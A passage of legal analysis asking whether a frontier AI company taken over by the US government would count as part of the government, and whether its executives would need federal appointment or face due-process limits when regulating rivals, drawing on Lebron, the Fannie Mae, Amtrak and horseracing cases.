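The rule has critics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes*, a comment on the trial court's decision in Herron's case, doubts that it should matter how long the government intends to keep control. It reasons that the government must respect the First Amendment when it runs universities, housing projects and railways, even though private owners could run them instead. If a company under an official's control fires an employee for her opinions, she suffers the same harm whether that control ends next year or never. A law review comment, *Are Fannie Mae and Freddie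 Mac State Actors?*, argues that indefinite control should satisfy *Lebron*, or that the government has become so entwined with the companies that the Constitution should apply to their foreclosures.

The best reason for the rule is practical. A company that the government rescues for a year still has private shareholders, contracts and employees. If its constitutional status changed when officials arrived and changed back when they left, every foreclosure and dismissal in between would follow different rules. This argument is convincing for a short rescue but much less so after 18 years.

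Both cases also concerned things any private company might do, namely ending a consultant's contract and foreclosing on a loan. Lynch pointed out that the homeowners had not accused the FHFA of using any power beyond those contractual rights. Neither court had to decide whether a company in conservatorship could regulate its competitors. A judge facing that question might give more weight to Kennedy's opinion, which concerned regulatory power. Under current case law, though, she would probably treat the company as private and ask whether an agency supervised it.

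Whether a company counts as governmental can also vary outside constitutional law. The First Circuit has held that Fannie Mae is a federal instrumentality under an older rule that protects such bodies from liability for their agents' unauthorised acts (reported by the legal news service Mealey's, 2019). Larkfield's lawyers could not safely treat a ruling like that as proof that the company was governmental for every purpose.

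### The mortgage companies in 2025 and 2026

The government's control over the two companies has become more direct since Lynch wrote. Bill Pulte became the FHFA's director in March 2025. He soon dismissed a large share of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding any office at either company. The economist Simon Johnson, one of the dismissed directors, considers the move legally dubious, while the FHFA says Pulte has the authority.

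Pulte was still chairman of both companies in autumn 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had fired about a dozen officials from Fannie Mae's ethics and internal investigations unit. The unit had been looking into whether senior officials improperly ordered staff to obtain the mortgage records of New York Attorney General Letitia James and others.

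The administration has also used the companies to carry out housing policy. On 22 October 2026 Trump signed an executive order on housing costs that partly concerns mortgage insurance, which borrowers pay for and which protects the lender. Under the order, the FHFA's director may have both companies run a pilot programme to find borrowers who no longer need the insurance and help them cancel it, as National Law Review's *New Executive Order Targets Mortgage Insurance, Manufactured Housing, and Title Insurance* explains. The director must first decide that the pilot would serve the American public as well as the companies or the FHFA. A creditor protecting a loan would have little reason to run such a programme, which looks more like the policymaking that Scalia saw at Amtrak.

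An end to government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now seems further away. In June 2026 Trump gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence. Analysts quoted in *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) doubted that he could also manage a sale of the companies. In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the administration to address their ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. By mid-November the push to end government control had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026).

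Someone suing Fannie Mae today would therefore have better facts than Herron or the Rhode Island homeowners did. The signs of an exit that Lynch mentioned have faded, and a federal official, Pulte, chairs both boards. But that probably would not be enough in the D.C. Circuit, where Herron lost even on the assumption that the government would never give up control. Pulte's chairmanship and the delay do not change the 2008 statute, which still describes a rescue.

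The shareholders also still have enforceable rights. Asianet Newsable reports that in July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a judgment of about $812 million against the FHFA over a 2012 decision to send the companies' profits to the Treasury. It would be odd to call the companies part of the government while their private investors can still win damages for what the government took from them.

### Why the horseracing authority is private

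The government neither owns the Authority nor chooses its directors, but the Authority has regulatory powers that Fannie Mae lacks. Gulf Coast argued that these powers make the Authority part of the government, and that its directors must therefore be appointed under Article II.

Duncan applied *Lebron* and rejected the argument. The Authority's founders incorporated it under Delaware law shortly before Congress passed the Act, so Congress did not create it by special law. Duncan described its purpose as a private association's effort to address doping and safety in its own sport, and he did not count that as a governmental objective. A committee of the Authority, not the government, selects its directors.

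Duncan's argument about the directors is strong, and his point about Delaware is at least literally correct. His view of the Authority's purpose is harder to accept. Congress gave the Authority the job of writing and enforcing national rules, and elsewhere in the same opinion Duncan described its enforcement work as quintessentially executive. A body that does executive work under a federal statute is almost certainly furthering some governmental objective. This flaw does not change his result, because the Authority would still fail the other two conditions.

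Gulf Coast warned that if *Lebron* is the test, Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by handing executive power to a corporation that it neither created nor controlled. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. In his account, the less control the government has over a company, the less likely the company is to count as governmental, but the harder it is to show that the company is subordinate to an agency, as the nondelegation doctrine requires.

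But Commerce could supervise Larkfield closely enough to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine without gaining permanent power over its board. The executives could then help with federal work while remaining outside the government. Most of the safer arrangements for Larkfield work this way.

### Three takeovers of Larkfield

No decided case quite matches a company that private founders built and the government later took over permanently. The table applies *Lebron*'s conditions to the existing examples and to Larkfield, assuming the government owns it permanently but leaves it under its original state charter.

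| Company | Created by special law | Governmental objectives | Permanent power to appoint most directors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governmental |
| Fannie Mae in conservatorship | Yes | Yes | No | Private |
| The Authority | No | No, according to Duncan | No | Private |
| Larkfield, permanently owned | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |

#### A temporary seizure

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into Larkfield's systems, and Congress lets the Commerce Department seize the company for six months but requires the department to return it to its owners afterwards. Larkfield would remain a private company, even if Commerce replaced the whole board in the meantime. This result is firm because Scalia excluded temporary control from his test, and the appeals courts have applied that exclusion to far longer takeovers.

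The private nondelegation doctrine would still apply to the executives, and Commerce's own orders would still be government acts. If the department told Larkfield to cut off a newspaper because of its editorials, the paper could challenge the order under the First Amendment even though Larkfield was private.

The company's status would matter less if officials took over the building and ran the laboratory in the government's name. The executives might then be working directly for Commerce, whatever happened to the company.

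#### An open-ended conservatorship

Now suppose Larkfield is close to bankruptcy. Commerce becomes its conservator and hands the daily work back to the chief executive. The statute sets no end date, but the conservatorship's stated purpose is to restore the company to a sound condition.

Larkfield would very probably be private. Its private status would be even clearer than Fannie Mae's, because Congress did not create Larkfield. This conclusion is a little less certain than the one about a six-month seizure, because it depends on appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court has never reviewed. But at least four circuits agree, and none has ruled the other way.

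The outcome is much more open to argument if Larkfield is financially healthy and Congress takes it over for national security. Sentelle and Lynch called the mortgage conservatorships temporary because a company's rescue can be completed. Larkfield would not need rescuing, and a statute might let Commerce keep control "for as long as frontier models endanger the nation", which could be for ever. Control that the government may keep indefinitely, for a purpose with no natural end, is difficult to distinguish from permanent control, though Commerce could reply that it remained free to hand the company back at any time.

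If Congress wanted Larkfield to stay private, it could give the conservatorship a purpose that the department could complete, or make it expire unless Congress renewed it. Repeated renewals might eventually lead a court to suspect evasion, though Herron's case suggests that a long delay alone would not be enough.

#### Permanent majority ownership

In the third version, Congress buys 60 percent of Larkfield's shares and forbids the government to sell them. The President appoints five of the nine directors, with no end date. The chief executive and three of her colleagues keep the other seats. Congress directs the company to put public safety and national security ahead of profit.

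If Congress also dissolves the old corporation and sets up a new one by statute with the same staff and assets, Larkfield is part of the government, even if its charter calls it "private." This result is also firm, because the new corporation meets all three of *Lebron*'s conditions and closely resembles Amtrak.

If Larkfield keeps its original Delaware charter, it is arguable whether the company is part of the government. An opponent of governmental status would say that the first condition should be read literally, and that Duncan counted the Authority's Delaware incorporation against governmental status. But the government also did not choose the Authority's board, so Duncan never had to decide whether the lack of a special law is enough by itself to rule out governmental status.

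The case for governmental status is stronger. Kennedy put more weight on who owned and directed Amtrak than on how it began. The government corporations that Scalia surveyed, which Duncan lists in a footnote, include the Panama Railroad Company, a private New York company that the United States acquired in 1904 along with the canal project. Scalia did not rule on that company's status, but its inclusion suggests that a purchase can have the same effect as a founding statute. If the charter always decided the matter, the government could avoid the Constitution by buying companies instead of creating them, which is the kind of evasion that *Lebron* was meant to stop.

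An ordinary purchase without the ban on selling would suggest that the government's control was temporary. Scalia gave private companies whose stock comes into federal ownership as an example of temporary control, and Lynch thought it important that nothing obliged the Treasury to keep its interest in Fannie Mae. If the government could sell its Larkfield shares next year, it would have a majority but no permanent authority over the board. Senator Sanders's bill would probably not meet the third condition either, because it would give the government exactly half of the shares.

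Congress could give Larkfield a new federal charter and let the company inspect and fine its rivals under clear statutory standards. The private nondelegation doctrine would not then require Commerce to approve each fine. The President's five appointees to the board would probably vote to keep the chief executive, since they would need her. But that would mean the board had chosen her, and Justice Alito objected to Amtrak's president in 2015 for much the same reason.

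## Would the executives have to be appointed as federal officers?

If Larkfield's chief executive held a federal office, a rival could challenge her decisions by arguing that a company board had no power to appoint her.

The Supreme Court developed the modern test for who is an officer in two cases. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), congressional leaders had chosen some of the members of the new Federal Election Commission. The Court held that people who exercise "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" are officers. As appointed, the commissioners could not make rules, decide which candidates qualified for public money, or sue people who broke the law. They could collect and publish information about elections, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

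*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned the administrative law judges who hear the SEC's cases. Agency staff, not the commissioners, had selected them. The Court explained that an officer must also hold a "continuing" position established by law, and the judges did, because they had career appointments to a post defined by statute. They were officers even though the SEC could review their decisions, which became final if it chose not to. Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of these judges had penalised, won a new hearing before a different official. If a statute let Larkfield's chief executive fine a rival, and the fine stood unless the Commerce Department stepped in, the rival could ask for the same remedy.

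A position can be continuing without being permanent. In 1879 the Court held that surgeons who examined pension claimants were not officers, because they worked only when the pensions office called them in. But an independent counsel, a prosecutor with a single investigation to complete, was an officer. If officials seized Larkfield for six months and had its chief executive run it in the government's name, her post would probably be continuing, provided a successor would inherit the same duties. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, says in *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that Congress could not avoid the Clause by letting the post expire and renewing it every six months.

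The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) identifies three recognised kinds of significant authority: making rules, enforcing the law, and presiding over contested hearings. Courts have not settled whether awarding grants and contracts also counts. The table applies these categories to Larkfield, assuming it has become part of the government.

| Power | Would it make the chief executive an officer? |
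|---|---|
| Operating the laboratory | Mostly no, though signing contracts that bind the government might |
| Releasing models | Not for ordinary releases, but probably yes if she issues final safety certificates |
| Allocating computing capacity | Unsettled, but it resembles deciding who qualifies for public money, as in *Buckley* |
| Inspecting and penalising rivals | Yes for fines and lawsuits, though inspection alone might not |

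Few other people at Larkfield would need appointments. Deputy marshals who make arrests and government lawyers who argue cases are not officers. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that the law gives those powers to their superiors, whom they only assist. An engineer who inspected a rival's laboratory for a properly appointed chief executive would likewise be an ordinary employee.

### Does the test apply outside the government?

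Everyone in *Buckley* and *Lucia* already worked for the government, so neither case decided whether a private company's directors can be officers. Gulf Coast Racing argued that they can. Duncan rejected that argument for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, and his reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The Appointments Clause covers officers "of the United States", so it applies only to people who are part of the government.
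2. *Lebron*, the Amtrak billboard case, determines whether a corporation is part of the government.
3. The horseracing Authority fails that test.
4. Its directors therefore cannot be officers, however much power they hold.

He added that no court had applied *Buckley* to private persons since the Supreme Court decided *Lebron* in 1995.

The Cato Institute disputes this first step in a brief it filed with the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Volokh, who drafted it with a law school clinic. It argues that neither part of the test in *Buckley* and *Lucia* depends on who employs someone. On this view, the Authority's directors are officers because they help make rules that bind a whole industry and the Authority is a permanent body, and their appointments are invalid because no president, department head or court made them.

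Volokh had offered historical support in his earlier brief, which the Volokh Conspiracy reproduced. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), an importer objected that a merchant who had valued its goods for the customs service had not been properly appointed. The Supreme Court held that the merchant was not an officer because he worked only occasionally, on particular disputes. Volokh argued that if private persons could never be officers, the Court could have said so without discussing the merchant's duties. This is modest evidence, because courts often decide a case on one ground without rejecting another. Volokh also argued in the alternative that a body that makes and enforces federal law does work that traditionally belongs to the government and should therefore count as public.

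The Justice Department once took a similar view. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), a continuing position is a federal office if it carries "a portion of the sovereign powers of the federal government", meaning in practice the power to bind other people, or the government itself, for the public benefit. Most contractors lack this power because they sell goods and services, and their decisions usually have no legal effect until an official adopts them. But a contractor who held it on a continuing basis would need an appointment. Congress could not, for example, have a contractor supervise the Justice Department in place of an appointed Attorney General.

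On that reasoning, a long-term contract under which Larkfield's chief executive fined unsafe developers would make her an officer even if Larkfield remained private.

The office changed its advice on 16 January 2025, four days before President Joe Biden's term ended. It told agencies that people need appointments only if their positions are part of the government for constitutional purposes, and that agencies should look to *Lebron* and the cases following it for guidance on that question. The office described this advice as largely consistent with its 2007 opinion, which had also cited *Lebron*. That description is hard to reconcile with what the 2007 opinion said about contractors. The opinion even called it an "error" for the office to have concluded in 1996 that the clause does not apply to people outside federal employment. Duncan did not have to resolve the matter, because he thought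 only the Supreme Court could adopt an alternative to *Lebron*.

The Office of Legal Counsel's best argument for the narrower reading comes from *Adkins*, the 1940 coal case. The Supreme Court let private producers play a substantial and continuing part in setting prices because they were subordinate to a federal commission. If every private person with a significant role in a federal programme needed an appointment, that arrangement would seem unlawful. Volokh answers that supervision affects only whether someone is a principal or an inferior officer.

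A simpler answer is that the coal boards only made proposals, which may not amount to significant authority. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), which concerned a panel of experts who recommend preventive health care. When the panel only gave advice, its members were ordinary employees, but they became officers after Congress required insurers to cover some of the services they recommended. A test based on power could therefore leave *Adkins* intact, and it would not require an appointment for a Larkfield executive who only recommended fines.

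For now, most of the authority supports the Fifth Circuit. The Fourth Circuit took the same approach in 2018 to the body that runs Washington's main airports, and the Eighth Circuit agreed in a horseracing judgment that the Supreme Court later vacated. A court following these decisions would hold that Larkfield's executives need no appointments if the company is private.

But this use of *Lebron* is odd, because Scalia developed the test to stop the government from escaping constitutional limits through a corporation, and Duncan used it to free a corporation's directors from one of those limits. The Office of Legal Counsel also acknowledged that the test's exact wording may not suit every case, because the precedents concern government corporations. A court might adapt it for an individual contractor or a company that the government seized.

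### Does the private nondelegation doctrine close the gap?

The Cato Institute extends Gulf Coast's warning about evasion, arguing that the government could also use private companies to suppress speech or violate due process. This argument goes too far for a corporation that the government creates and permanently controls, because that corporation would count as part of the government under *Lebron*. The argument is stronger for an existing company whose directors the government does not choose.

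Duncan replies that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents such evasion. This reply works well if an agency makes every decision. If the Commerce Secretary must approve each fine that Larkfield's chief executive proposes, the Secretary is responsible for the fine, and it matters much less who selected the chief executive.

It works less well under the Sixth Circuit's more lenient approach, which can allow a private body to impose a penalty before the agency reviews it. Larkfield's chief executive would then have much the same authority over fines as the judges in *Lucia* had over their cases. The Constitution requires a public authority to appoint those judges, but a private board would have chosen her. The private nondelegation doctrine governs her decisions but doesn't make anyone answerable for choosing her, which is one purpose of the Appointments Clause.

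Duncan's answer also depends on a doctrine that Justice Jackson doubts and Volokh rejects. If the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine but agreed with Duncan about appointments, neither the doctrine nor the appointments rule would restrain a private Larkfield. Rivals could still invoke the Due Process Clause, but it would help them less if the executives had no financial stake in the outcome. Volokh urged the justices to consider the two questions together partly for this reason.

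### Amtrak's president

If Larkfield became part of the government, the argument about private persons would no longer matter. The closest example would then be Amtrak's president, whom the other eight directors had chosen.

Justice Alito questioned this arrangement in a separate opinion in the 2015 Amtrak case. He reasoned that the people who head an agency should be principal officers, who must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Amtrak's president had not been appointed that way, although he voted alongside directors who had. Alito also noted that, according to the freight railroads, Amtrak's directors did not take the oath to uphold the Constitution that federal officers must take. He thought the people running a government body had to meet these requirements even if the body looked like a company.

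Amtrak's defenders could argue that its president was an inferior officer because he worked for the board, but he would cast the deciding vote when the board split four to four, which is hard to call subordinate. Alito wrote only for himself, and the Court did not decide the issue. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, that court held that the provision for an arbitrator to settle disputes over the performance standards violated the Appointments Clause, because the arbitrator could make final decisions without having been nominated by the President or confirmed by the Senate.

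A permanently government-owned Larkfield would be in a weaker position than Amtrak if the President appointed only five of its nine directors. Amtrak's president was chosen by publicly appointed directors. Larkfield's other four directors, the chief executive and her three colleagues, would hold their seats because private shareholders or a private board had once chosen them. If the board could fine rivals, all four would be voting on the use of federal power.

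Congress could remove the executives from the board and let them manage the company under it. The remaining directors might then be able to appoint the chief executive, since a board can count as the head of a department if it leads a freestanding part of the executive branch. If Larkfield operated under the Commerce Department, the board would not qualify, and the Secretary should appoint her instead.

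### Advisers who make the decisions

Instead of appointing the executives, the government might say that they only give advice. It has used this defence in lawsuits over Elon Musk, the businessman who in early 2025 became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a project to cut federal spending and staff.

Current and former employees of the foreign aid agency USAID sued in Maryland, claiming that Musk had acted as an officer without the Senate's consent. The government replied that he was only an adviser to the President and that agency officials had made the decisions. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang found that Musk and DOGE had in effect controlled the agency directly and had probably violated the Constitution (Pierson, 2025, *US judge finds Musk's USAID cuts likely unconstitutional*). He ordered them to restore employees' access to the agency's computer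 systems. He thought the mass dismissals and contract cancellations were probably unconstitutional too, but he did not reverse them because the plaintiffs had not sued the government officials who approved them.

The Fourth Circuit suspended Chuang's order later that month, but the lawsuit continued. In 2026 the Maryland court refused to stop the plaintiffs' lawyers from questioning Musk under oath, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026).

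States and non-profit groups brought similar claims in Washington. Business Standard's *Musk must face lawsuit over alleged unconstitutional role as Trump advisor* reports that in March 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan dismissed part of their case but let the Appointments Clause claim proceed. She found that the plaintiffs had alleged in enough detail that the head of DOGE personally decided to end grants, contracts and jobs. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bid to Kill Embarrassing Musk Lawsuit Fails Miserably* quotes her as writing that this person was "not merely an influential advisor". The ruling does not establish that Musk was an officer, because she was only deciding whether the claim could continue. The administration maintains that he never formally led DOGE.

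Musk worked for the government, so these cases will not decide whether the clause covers a private company's managers. They concern someone who allegedly used an officer's powers without holding an office created by Congress. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described as open the question of whether the clause covers such a person. *Lucia* refers to a position established by law, which suggests that someone without one is not an officer. But the D.C. Circuit remarked in 2012 that it would be "anomalous" to exempt someone with significant authority just because nobody had formally created the job. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that using such authority outside an office authorised by Congress is itself unconstitutional.

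For Larkfield, the answer depends in practice on who makes the final decisions. The D.C. Circuit has held that staff may plan and even carry out a policy if a properly appointed official has final authority over it. Commerce could therefore rely heavily on the chief executive's advice about which models were dangerous. But if she ordered a rival to shut down a model without the Secretary's knowledge, calling her an adviser would be a weak defence.

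### How to appoint the incumbents

The more direct solution is to appoint the executives to federal posts. The President could nominate them for the Senate's approval. If they were inferior officers, Congress could instead let the Commerce Secretary appoint them.

A single sentence giving the Secretary the power to appoint Larkfield's chief executive would be enough. Congress does not have to use the word "appoint", but vague wording makes lawsuits more likely. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court had to read a 1999 statute together with a 1966 reorganisation plan, which Congress had ratified in 1984, to conclude that the Health Secretary could appoint the medical experts.

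The Commerce Secretary could not delegate the decision to a deputy, but others could do most of the work of selecting a candidate. In 1867 the Court accepted the appointment of a Treasury clerk whom a lower official had selected with the Treasury Secretary's approval. Larkfield's former board could similarly recommend the company's chief executive, as long as the Commerce Secretary was free to choose someone else.

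Congress could not appoint her by naming her in the statute. It may create federal offices and set reasonable qualifications for them, but the Constitution gives others the power to choose the officers. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board overseeing Washington's airports because Congress had filled it with its own members. Congress then replaced the requirement that board members come from Congress with a list of qualifications. The D.C. Circuit struck down the new board too, partly because few people other than current and former members of the relevant congressional committees could meet those qualifications in practice.

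Those cases raised a more serious problem than a takeover statute would, because Congress was keeping power for itself. Still, a requirement that Larkfield's head have "led the training of its three most recent models" might leave the Secretary with only one candidate. Requiring five years' senior experience at any frontier AI developer would leave a real choice. Congress could also tell the Secretary to consider the incumbents first. The Supreme Court has upheld a similar rule for a commission on criminal sentences, under which the President had to consider a list of six judges but did not have to choose from it.

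#### Adding duties to a job

Congress can sometimes give an officer new work without a second appointment. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), two Marines argued that the military judges in their cases needed separate appointments as judges. The Supreme Court disagreed because the judges were already commissioned military officers whom the President had appointed with the Senate's consent, and taking part in military justice was closely related to an officer's ordinary duties.

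This does not help Larkfield's executives, because they have no federal office to which Congress could add duties. They hold posts created by the company's charter and get their authority from its board. A statute providing that "the chief executive of Larkfield shall also license frontier models" would give a new federal job to someone who had never received a federal appointment. Congress could, however, give the licensing work to an existing Commerce official if it was closely enough related to her present duties.

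Designating the executives temporarily would not solve the problem either. The President may direct certain people to fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post for a limited time, but the general vacancies statute mostly covers people who already work for the government.

#### Staying inferior

The Commerce Secretary could appoint the chief executive only if the chief executive was an inferior officer. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) defines inferior officers as people whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by officers whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court held that judges on a military appeals court were inferior officers, even though no single superior controlled everything they did. One senior official set their procedures and could remove them from judicial work without giving a reason, and another court could review their decisions.

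Supervision has to include the power to review important decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Commerce Secretary had appointed patent judges whose rulings no senior executive official could overturn. The Supreme Court held that this authority was too great for inferior officers. It left the judges in place but gave the director of the patent office discretion to review their rulings.

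In *Braidwood*, the experts were inferior officers because it was enough that the Health Secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The Court added that a superior need not be able to make a subordinate take a particular action against someone, such as opening an investigation. Larkfield's chief executive could therefore keep some independence in choosing what to investigate. To be safe, the statute should let the Secretary dismiss her at will and reverse her decisions.

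An appointment would let her do more than a private manager could. If Larkfield remained private, the Fifth Circuit would probably require Commerce to approve an inspection before it began. As a properly appointed officer, she could order the inspection herself and impose a fine that the Secretary could review. The statute would still have to give her adequate guidance, and the limits on searches would still apply.

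In return, she would lose much of her job security. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the FTC from dismissal without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* explains that the ruling covers commissioners at similar agencies who exercise executive power, although the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. So even if Congress put Larkfield's executives on a regulatory commission, it probably could not stop a president from removing them for refusing to release a model.

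### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

The Army has shown that the government can appoint technology executives while they keep their private jobs. In June 2025 it commissioned four as part-time advisers in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil (then at OpenAI) and Bob McGrew (a former OpenAI research chief). The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes their role as working on targeted projects. Three more joined on 10 June 2026. According to Sampson's *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (2026), the Army has cut the time it takes to bring in officers this way from more than 18 months to about six.

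All seven became lieutenant colonels. Federal law lets the President appoint reserve officers up to that rank without the Senate's consent, which higher ranks require. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel has also concluded that the President may delegate the appointment of inferior military officers to a department head.

These commissions would be a useful model for getting advice from Larkfield's executives, but not for letting them regulate. According to Univision's *Trump integra a ejecutivos de Meta, OpenAI y Palantir al Ejército*, the first four officers serve about 120 hours a year. They advise the Army's leaders instead of commanding civilian companies, and Bosworth's commission gives him no federal authority over Meta's competitors.

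Under *Weiss*, Congress or the Army could give such an officer related military duties without another appointment. If the Army seized a laboratory to build military systems, running it might count as a related duty. It would be much harder to justify deciding which hospitals and start-ups could rent its computers as an Army officer's work, and harder still to justify fining commercial developers. Larkfield's executives should be appointed to civilian posts created for those powers.

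Executives who are appointed as officers also keep their outside interests. The Army's new officers still work for technology companies, some of which hold large defence contracts. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, reports growing concern about conflicts of interest. Larkfield's executives would have a more direct conflict, because they could own shares in the company whose competitors they were regulating.

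## May executives with a stake in the company hold power over its rivals?

A valid appointment would resolve the objection that nobody with the proper authority had chosen Larkfield's chief executive. But if she refused a competitor's request for computing time, the competitor could still object under the Due Process Clause that she owned shares in Larkfield. The D.C. Circuit has held that the clause can bar a self-interested body from regulating its rivals even when that body is part of the government.

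### Amtrak returns to the D.C. Circuit

After the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that Amtrak had acted as part of the government, the freight railroads stopped disputing its status. They argued instead that Amtrak should not be allowed to help write performance standards for the companies whose tracks it used, because it would profit from strict standards.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2016) accepted this argument for the D.C. Circuit in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*. She reduced the case to two questions: whether due process forbids Congress to let a self-interested body regulate its competitors, and whether the 2008 railway statute had let one do so.

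She had two precedents on the first question, and neither was a close match. The railroads relied on *Carter Coal*, in which large coal producers had set labour costs for smaller ones. The government relied on a 1979 decision about an FTC commissioner who had publicly called for limits on television advertising to children shortly before the FTC proposed some. The D.C. Circuit had let him take part in making the rule. It said that anyone challenging an official's role in rulemaking must show by clear and convincing evidence that the official has an "unalterably closed mind".

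Brown thought the 1979 case involved a different kind of bias, because the commissioner had strong opinions about policy, as rulemakers usually do, whereas Amtrak had money at stake. The trial judge had suggested that Amtrak's political accountability made bias unlikely. Brown replied that the Constitution's checks on self-interest were designed for legislators, presidents and judges, and work poorly for administrative bodies.

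The government also denied that Amtrak was self-interested, since Congress required it to pursue public goals such as cheaper fares for disabled passengers. Brown answered that many companies have to obey costly laws and still try to make money. Congress had told Amtrak to operate as a for-profit corporation and maximise its revenues. It had also allowed Amtrak's officers to earn more than officers of other railways in any year when Amtrak received no federal assistance.

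Amtrak and the freight railroads competed for what Brown called "scarce track", though not for customers. To meet a punctuality standard, a freight railroad might have to reschedule its own trains, postpone maintenance or reroute cargo. Otherwise, it faced a greater risk of being investigated and having to pay damages to Amtrak. Brown considered this pressure to comply a form of regulatory power, although a separate federal board would decide whether the railroad was liable.

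She concluded that Congress must choose. The bodies it charters may "either compete, as market participants, or regulate, as official bodies."

Brown's reading of *Carter Coal* is close to the one Volokh defends. Volokh had filed a brief supporting the railroads, and Brown cited one of his articles. Her ruling does not bind other appeals courts. Her finding that Amtrak was self-interested is also open to some doubt, because the government owned most of Amtrak's stock and higher revenues would mainly have reduced its subsidies. A rival of Larkfield would have an easier case, since Larkfield's executives could profit personally.

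### The arbitrator

The Amtrak case then went back to the trial court, which declared the whole procedure for writing the standards unconstitutional. The government appealed, arguing that the only defect was the binding arbitration clause.

Judge Patricia Millett agreed with the government in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), a two-to-one decision. The arbitration clause would have let an arbitrator impose Amtrak's preferred standards over the objections of its co-author, the Federal Railroad Administration. Without that clause, no standard could take effect unless a neutral agency consented. Amtrak could still draft standards and argue for them, but Millett pointed out that all sorts of self-interested parties try to persuade regulators.

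Judge David Tatel dissented. He understood the 2016 ruling to forbid Amtrak from taking any part in developing the standards, and he noted that nobody had ever used the arbitration clause. Some of Brown's language supports his reading, because she had written that government oversight would not have cured the constitutional defect in the coal producers' power in *Carter Coal*.

But Brown had also explained in a footnote why *Currin* and *Adkins*, the tobacco and coal-price cases, did not help Amtrak. In those cases a public official could resist the industry, whereas the arbitrator made it harder for the railway agency to resist Amtrak. Millett based her opinion on that footnote, and her reading is better because Tatel's would be hard to reconcile with *Adkins*, where the Supreme Court let coal producers propose minimum prices for their own industry.

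The judges also disagreed about whether the agency was neutral. It belonged to the same branch of government as Amtrak, and its mandate did not require it to protect freight companies. Millett thought the agency only had to be able to stop a self-serving proposal, not to represent Amtrak's rivals.

### Why the horseracing directors won

The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar due process claim in June 2026, in the opinion that struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The horsemen's associations argued that the Act let people with a financial interest in racing regulate their competitors. They said *Carter Coal* did not require proof of an actual conflict, because the Supreme Court had objected to regulators whose interests "may be" adverse to those of others in the business.

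Duncan disagreed, in part because the Act's conflict-of-interest rules defeated the facial challenge. The rules exclude anyone who has a financial interest in the horses the Act covers or supplies goods or services to them, officers and policymakers in industry organisations, and the employees and close relatives of all these people. The associations objected that the rules did not mention interests in racetracks, but this did not persuade him.

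The associations also challenged the particular people who ran the Authority. After a one-day trial, the district judge found that the associations had offered only biographies of the board and committee members. A career in racing might disqualify someone from a seat reserved for outsiders, but it did not show that she would make money from a ruling against a trainer. Duncan saw no error in that finding.

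This result is compatible with the Amtrak ruling because Amtrak itself competed with the freight railroads for track, whereas the Authority does not race horses. The associations therefore had to show that its individual directors had something to gain, and they lacked the evidence.

Larkfield's rivals would have evidence both that the company competes with them and, from its share register and employment contracts, of what each executive stood to gain. A takeover statute that copied the Act's conflict rules would be easier for the government to defend, but those rules would disqualify nearly all the executives the government wanted to keep.

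### Fines and other individual decisions

Brown decided her case under the more lenient standard that courts apply to rulemaking and declined to rely on stricter cases about officials who act as judges. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case made money from convicting people. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the fines went to the town rather than the mayor, but the Court still found a violation because he was responsible for the town's finances.

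If Larkfield's chief executive decided whether a rival had broken a safety rule and how much to fine it, she would be acting as a judge, so these cases would apply to her. In *Ward*, the village argued that the defendant could have a new trial before an impartial court, but the Supreme Court answered that he was entitled to an impartial judge in the first place. A fine imposed by a self-interested executive would therefore probably be invalid even if the rival could appeal to the Commerce Department, and even in the Sixth Circuit, which accepts later review under the private nondelegation doctrine.

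Courts give prosecutors more latitude than they give judges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a federal official assessed penalties for child labour and his agency received some of the money, because a separate judge heard any dispute. An executive who only proposed a fine would be in a better legal position than one who imposed it. But she would have a far larger personal interest than the official in *Marshall*, who earned nothing from the penalties.

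### Who gets the computers?

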